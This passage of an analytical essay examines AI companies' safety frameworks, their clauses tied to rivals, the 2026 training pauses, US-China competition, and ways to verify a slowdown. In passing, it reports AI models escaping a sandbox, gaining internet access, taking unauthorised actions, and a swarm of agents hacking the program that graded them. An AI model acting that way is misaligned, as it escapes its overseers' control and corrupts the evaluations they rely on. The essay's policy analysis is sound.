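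In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution. An army would record what a weapon's sensors saw and what its operator ordered during each attack. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. If another country questioned the attack, the army would produce the record and inspectors would check it against the code. This would expose a forged record, but not an attack that the army never recorded. It would also work badly for a drone that loses contact and explodes with its data on board, and armies most want autonomy when jamming cuts off contact.

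Limits on things that inspectors can see, such as the number or range of armed drones, would be easier to check, but they would also restrict drones that a person controls. A government could instead develop software for autonomous weapons without fielding it. Britain took five months to respond in kind to Germany's chlorine attacks in 1915, largely because it had to produce the gas, but an army that already had the drones and tested software might match a violation in days or weeks. That would make it less dangerous to be the first to hold back, although a rival might see the finished software as proof that the government was planning to cheat.

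## AI companies: safety commitments that depend on rivals

The founders of OpenAI made the reciprocity argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

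Altman was right that Google was ahead, since it had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI laboratory, in 2014. But he did not say what he expected Google to do wrong, and for a while Google was more cautious than OpenAI. By 2021 it had a chatbot called LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within four months the company had opened its own chatbot to the public. Google would probably have done so eventually, but OpenAI's entry made the race start sooner.

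Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought powerful AI was coming whatever they did, and that people who worried about it should be among those building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as making AI safer across the whole industry than it would be "if we didn't exist".

Anthropic soon tried unilateral restraint. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn and took most of the market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the models already on sale had shrunk. This was a poor test of whether rivals copy restraint, because Anthropic had not announced what it was holding back, so OpenAI could hardly have responded.

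### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. These "if-then" rules require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) applies such rules to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

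Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and in 2025 it promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

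OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a model and write up the results. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff describe how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision and are overseen by a board committee. Outside experts may test the model or its safeguards, but OpenAI decides when to ask them.

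A framework of this kind makes no mention of rivals unless the company adds one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### OpenAI's four conditions

Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another company developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the danger to the world however careful OpenAI was, so OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own requirements in that area. It sets four conditions:

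1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
2. It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back up that claim.

This is a fairly demanding version of the reciprocity argument. OpenAI would have to confirm a particular act by a particular company, whereas the American directive that launched covert action in 1948 cited Soviet activities without giving an example. A forecast that a rival will soon be careless would not be enough. The fourth condition also prevents OpenAI from copying the rival completely.

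The second condition is the weakest, because OpenAI itself decides whether it is met and will often benefit from deciding that it is. The reasoning has some merit, since a second unguarded model may help terrorists very little if they can already use one. But if five companies reason this way, there will be five unguarded models, and a government that forces the first company to fix its model will gain almost nothing. The other companies' safeguards are worth keeping partly because the first company might be forced to fix its model.

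The fourth condition does little to constrain OpenAI if the rival has published its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards, so OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective than the rival.

Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it also weighs the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgement, so on a plain reading, a rival's careless release could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing any change to its rules.

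Google DeepMind had included a similar reservation two months earlier, saying that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. By the spring of 2025, each of these companies could therefore cite the others' conduct to justify weaker protections of its own.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. The company promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. The promise was never quite unconditional, and in October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its requirements if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

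On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

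Anthropic then concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. This is the reciprocity argument with "they already do it" changed to "they soon will." Anthropic gave up its general promise based on a prediction, whereas OpenAI requires proof of what a rival has done before it relaxes anything.

In a statement published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Governments had not acted as Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models were probably beyond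 what any single company could achieve. A RAND study had called the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible".

These are better reasons than the one about rivals, and they would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. But a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, or cannot protect it from thieves, has a reason to slow down. It needs the argument about rivals to justify carrying on.

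An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic still promises to do in response to competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
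| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises fit the assurance game described at the start. A company with a big lead loses little by holding back alone, and a company whose rivals are careful can expect them to hold back too. But the table leaves out the most likely case, a close race against at least one rival that is careless or whose safety nobody can judge. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case.

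The two companies also have opposite defaults when they lack evidence about rivals. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has to delay only once it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough evidence. However, Anthropic also promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do.

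Some of the new rules make the competitive argument harder to use. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with those companies, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the chief executive needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is separate from the shareholders and elects most of the board.

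Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. The April revision added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover, which softened the change but did not require it to pause. Later that month the Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

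Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, changed the definition of "highly capable", on which the first two promises depend. In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July it qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. That may be sensible, but a company that decides for itself when a promise starts to apply has some room to delay it.

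### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Criticism of Anthropic grew during the year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned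 from the company over safety, spoke to them.

Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had always called the policy a "living document", that it explained the change openly, and that it could instead have kept the old wording and quietly set the later safeguards low enough to meet. All of this is true, and quietly setting weak safeguards would have been worse.

But people make such promises in advance because they expect to be tempted to break them later. Anthropic withdrew this one before the hardest part to keep had applied. In May 2025 it had introduced safeguards for the level it had reached, at what it calls "reasonable costs". Rivals can now see that Anthropic would not hold back in a close race, so they have less reason to hold back themselves. The critics are right about that, even if Anthropic is also right that pausing alone would have achieved little.

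### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Until the summer of 2026, the companies mostly described slowing down as something others should organise. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

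Then an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing. On 18 August the company said it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

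About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents rather than matching OpenAI, and it revealed the pause only afterwards, so OpenAI could not have been counting on it.

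From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, this time both training and evaluation, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

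The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the training had stopped or how much other research continued. The company's account is somewhat more believable because it included an embarrassing admission that its models had got out.

The clearest opportunity for a rival was on the stock market. OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, and Curry (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that this could give Anthropic more room for its own sale. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion. Anthropic had probably planned to sell shares anyway, so OpenAI's decision may have hurt OpenAI more than it helped Anthropic.

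### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to make its models' weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

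The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier in the year. If the work is not good enough by January, the delay will lengthen.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new record-setting model for research to make later models more capable. This addresses the fear that AI will start improving AI faster than people can check the results. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require of every company.

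"A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, in a line quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. His reason was that leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

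| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the fast period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six weeks make so little difference because Anthropic's other research continues, and better methods can make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model understates that first figure slightly, and all the estimates are very uncertain. He and Amodei can both be right, because six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead and still do little to postpone the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to a driver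 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when Häggström wants the car to stop.

Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that morning. Investors may have thought the delay trivial, or been reassured that the company was taking care. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

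Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own on the same day. They called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it may exceed human intelligence, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The response was friendly, but a company gives up much less by calling for common standards than by postponing a training run. It is too early to know whether any rival will use the six weeks to get ahead.

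### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, held back in a different way, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the company did this to limit misuse, without waiting for an incident. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training. It published the model's weights on 4 November, and a company cannot withdraw published weights or monitor how people use them. It is also easier to remove a model's refusals than to teach it knowledge it never acquired, though someone with enough skill and data could add that knowledge through further training.

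The filtering appears to have done little harm to the model's general performance. A month after Moonshot released the weights, the model ranked first among those with published weights on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka. But Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33 per cent on the hacking test, so even with the filtering, Moonshot had released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

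Outsiders can check this case better than the American pauses, because anyone can download the model and test how well it hacks. But they can't inspect the training data or confirm that an unfiltered version would have scored 90.5 per cent. There is no good evidence yet that other companies have followed Moonshot. American companies had already filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, so Moonshot may have been following them. American companies often justify not slowing down alone by claiming that Chinese companies will accept no limits. Moonshot's filtering is at least one counterexample to that claim.

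### Embedded evaluators

Companies usually choose what outsiders learn about their models. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They judge whether its safety practices are good enough and whether it follows them.

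Such an evaluator could have confirmed OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay by looking at what was running on the companies' computers. It would also see problems that a company had left out of its reports. This would shorten the detection lag. If rivals trusted the evaluators, one company could hold back without taking another's word that it was doing the same.

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, including METR, and Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to the comparison in "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?" (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by the company can report a problem but cannot order the company to stop training, and the company can end the arrangement. Iklé identified the same weakness in arms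 control in 1961, when he asked what would happen after someone discovered a violation.

Amodei seems to accept the point. In November he asked Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also wants an exemption from competition law, since American companies might break it by agreeing to slow down.

### The White House accord

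In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic has its own commitment on evaluators, and Amodei says the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." A signatory that refused to let evaluators in would therefore be departing from a public text that its rivals had also signed.

An accord that advocates a step is weaker than a law that requires it, and two months later Amodei was still asking for such a law. Seven companies had made a similar commitment to the White House in July 2023, when they promised to have their models tested before release, including by outsiders. The promise helped make such testing normal, but each company still decided how much the testers saw.

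The accord would amount to verified mutual restraint only if the signatories also agreed on what to refrain from. Evaluators can check whether a company is following its own rules, but if each company has different rules, companies learn little from a rival's clean report about whether they can safely slow down.

### The "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives a more hopeful answer to the reciprocity argument, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or quality. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds dangerous AI.

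In his November essay, Amodei explains how this is meant to work. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

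If he is right, rivals do respond to restraint, and the reciprocity argument's prediction is too gloomy. The evidence for this is better than sceptics allow. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed about five months later. In 2025 OpenAI noted that two of its new internal reports paralleled ones in Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing risks came partly from Meta. When Amodei announced the commitment on evaluators on 12 September 2026, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Even CA23 (2026), whose *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* is a long attack on the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

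None of this shows that competition for staff was the cause. Amodei is the only source for most of the conversations he describes, and he has an interest in his account being believed. Governments were also pushing companies to adopt safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. OpenAI also made its promise on evaluators a few weeks after its model had escaped, when it had a strong reason to look careful.

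The safety practices that have spread most readily, such as publishing a framework or inviting evaluators in, cost a company little compared with leaving a model untrained for months. The escape clauses have spread too. Anthropic had one in October 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had theirs by April 2025, and Anthropic then went further than either. Because these clauses save money, companies have a reason to adopt them even if they don't attract job candidates.

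Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that getting ahead speeds up the whole field. A company also needs a lead if it is to take extra time for safety work. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it matters most. A six-week delay would use up that lead, and Anthropic's promise to hold back while it is ahead would lapse as soon as it believed it had lost its lead.

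## The race between the United States and China, and whether a slowdown could be checked

Congress could make every American AI company slow down at the same time, which would largely answer the companies' argument that they can't slow down unless their American rivals do. It has no such power over Chinese companies, so competition with China has become the standard objection to slowing AI down. Even people who want a slowdown often make it conditional on what China does.

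### The argument in 2026

In September Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. Two things had since changed his mind. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, and he thought an extra year or two of research might greatly reduce the danger.

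Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, then sets common limits for companies in democratic countries, and finally seeks an agreement with authoritarian governments. On 6 December he added that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he also wants the pause to be verifiable. Amodei does support shorter delays without China, which is consistent with his position as long as they use up less time than the American lead.

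President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Within a week of the summit, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

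Of the two games described at the start, Amodei is playing the assurance game. He would like both countries to hold back but doubts that China will, so good inspections could change his mind. Trump seems to prefer an American lead to a joint slowdown, so he is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone would not persuade him, because he would also have to believe that the danger was real.

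### Beijing's replies

Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Chinese commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

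Export controls give American companies a longer lead, and so more time to spend on safety. But Xiang points out that they also give Beijing less reason to agree to a joint halt, since stopping would leave China in second place. Amodei expects something less than a treaty. In his December statement he described a slowdown in which democracies restrict China's access to technology while the Chinese Communist Party limits AI on its own, because AI threatens its hold on power.

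In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published a plan for shared safety standards, a larger role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries. Neither would limit how fast anyone trains models, so China has not offered the United States a slowdown. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

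The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* is closer to the Chinese view of who should decide. It calls for a UN General Assembly process to decide how to verify limits on frontier AI, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a leading part. That would be fairer than an agreement among a few rich democracies, but it would probably be slow. Governments in Geneva took 13 years to agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons.

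### How far Chinese models trail

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably wider.

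The gap is far wider when measured in chips. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will supply only 4 per cent as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra (2025)).

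Chinese companies also use foreign chips, which the Huawei figures leave out. They rent some in data centres abroad and get others from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

*America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the ground that no other country can produce a frontier model. If the lead is real, three months leaves little room for a long pause but enough for modest rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the burden of outside safety audits and location checks for chips at "maybe another 1%". A burden that small would not give China the lead, so the reciprocity argument is a poor reason to reject such rules.

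### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1, using about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

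Using a competitor's model in this way usually breaks that company's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

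Sources disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, at least for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, too few to explain a whole frontier model. But Anthropic's count doesn't include any copying from other American companies' models.

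If distillation is the main reason China keeps up, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because a company that copies American models can't get far ahead of them. But if Chinese companies could keep the same pace without American models, a long American pause would let them pass. Someone who says both that China only copies and that it would race ahead during a pause needs to explain how it would do so without new American models to copy.

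### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American companies and officials describe a race to superintelligence without good evidence that the Chinese government is running one. He worries that the story serves as an argument against regulation, and that it could come true if Beijing believes it too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

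A November 2024 report shows what these critics have in mind. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The report offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

Published Chinese policy is mainly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well behind the frontier.

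There are good replies to Ó hÉigeartaigh. In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The government could adopt these companies' aims quickly, and perhaps secretly. Western governments took more than fourteen years to get solid proof of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, so the absence of a public Chinese AGI programme is weak evidence that no secret one exists.

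China is building very capable AI, and its companies would continue during an American pause. But no one has proven that its government is determined to reach superintelligence first and would refuse any agreement. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen quoted by Stan, described how the American story sounds in China. He argued that once people say AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that accepted this would have a reason to join the race if it had not already done so.

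### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

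A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When every team chooses its best reply to the others, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | The winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster when n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2 |
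|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (ne) | 0 |
| Only its own | c / (1 + (n − 1)e) | 33 per cent |
| Everyone's | Δ / e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team | 42 per cent |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that doesn't know either team's capability expects differences in capability to decide most races, so reducing safety is unlikely to change the result. If it learns that its own capability is low, it has more reason to gamble. If both teams learn that they are almost level, a small cut in safety is enough to win, and each has to fear that the other will make it. Adding a third team, when none of them knows any team's capability, raises the risk in the top row from 0 to 33 per cent.

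Under the last formula, the leader takes full precautions if its advantage is at least as large as e. Publishing the gap in chips might therefore calm the American side, but publishing a three-month gap between models might alarm it. Lower enmity also helps, because the leader then needs a smaller advantage to be careful.

The model gives more reason to worry about rankings and leaks than about inspection, because its teams can't make agreements and nobody can punish a team that cuts corners. With verification, each side could see whether the other was keeping a promise, which could make holding back worthwhile for both. But some of the same checks would reveal how strong each side was, so if the agreement collapsed, both might be left with the information that makes a race worse.

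### What inspectors could see

In June 2026 Anthropic said a real pause would require several companies, above all in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)). It also committed to researching verification, a commitment Akash welcomed in *Akash's Shortform*.

Most proposals for checking a slowdown start with specialised chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, while the code for a new training method fits on a laptop. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the chips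 would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 calculations, roughly the scale of the largest known training runs of early 2025.

Satellites can find a large data centre during construction. Epoch AI already estimates the power of large American data centres from satellite photographs of their cooling equipment and from public permits. Smaller sites are harder to spot. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts and could perform 10^25 calculations in a month, the level at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A large aluminium smelter can use more than 20 times as much power, so a cluster of that size could be hidden on an industrial site.

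A chip register would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those that American companies design, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Chinese factories would also have to report their output and let inspectors confirm it. Chips bought or smuggled before the agreement would be the weak point, since nobody has a complete list of them.

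A register is useful only if the chips stay where their owners say they are. To check, a trusted server can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. A chip that stops replying might be broken, disconnected or stolen, and someone would have to check in person.

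Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register, much as chemical weapons inspectors count shells. They need not examine every chip. If a share f of the chips at a site has taken part in forbidden work and inspectors test m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If one chip in a hundred took part, testing 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, as long as the test is reliable.

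### How to check what the chips are doing

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips had been used to train. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The chips' owner would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the record. The owner could not easily fake the record, because inspectors could rerun parts of the training and see whether they got the same weights.

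*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. The first is security features built into the chips. Two more use separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Trusted computers could rerun random pieces of recorded work without showing inspectors the model or its data. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules for large-scale AI, but many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

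If six layers of verification failed independently and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a secret data centre full of unregistered chips would escape the first three together, so detection would depend on intelligence agencies and people willing to talk.

| What inspectors check | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
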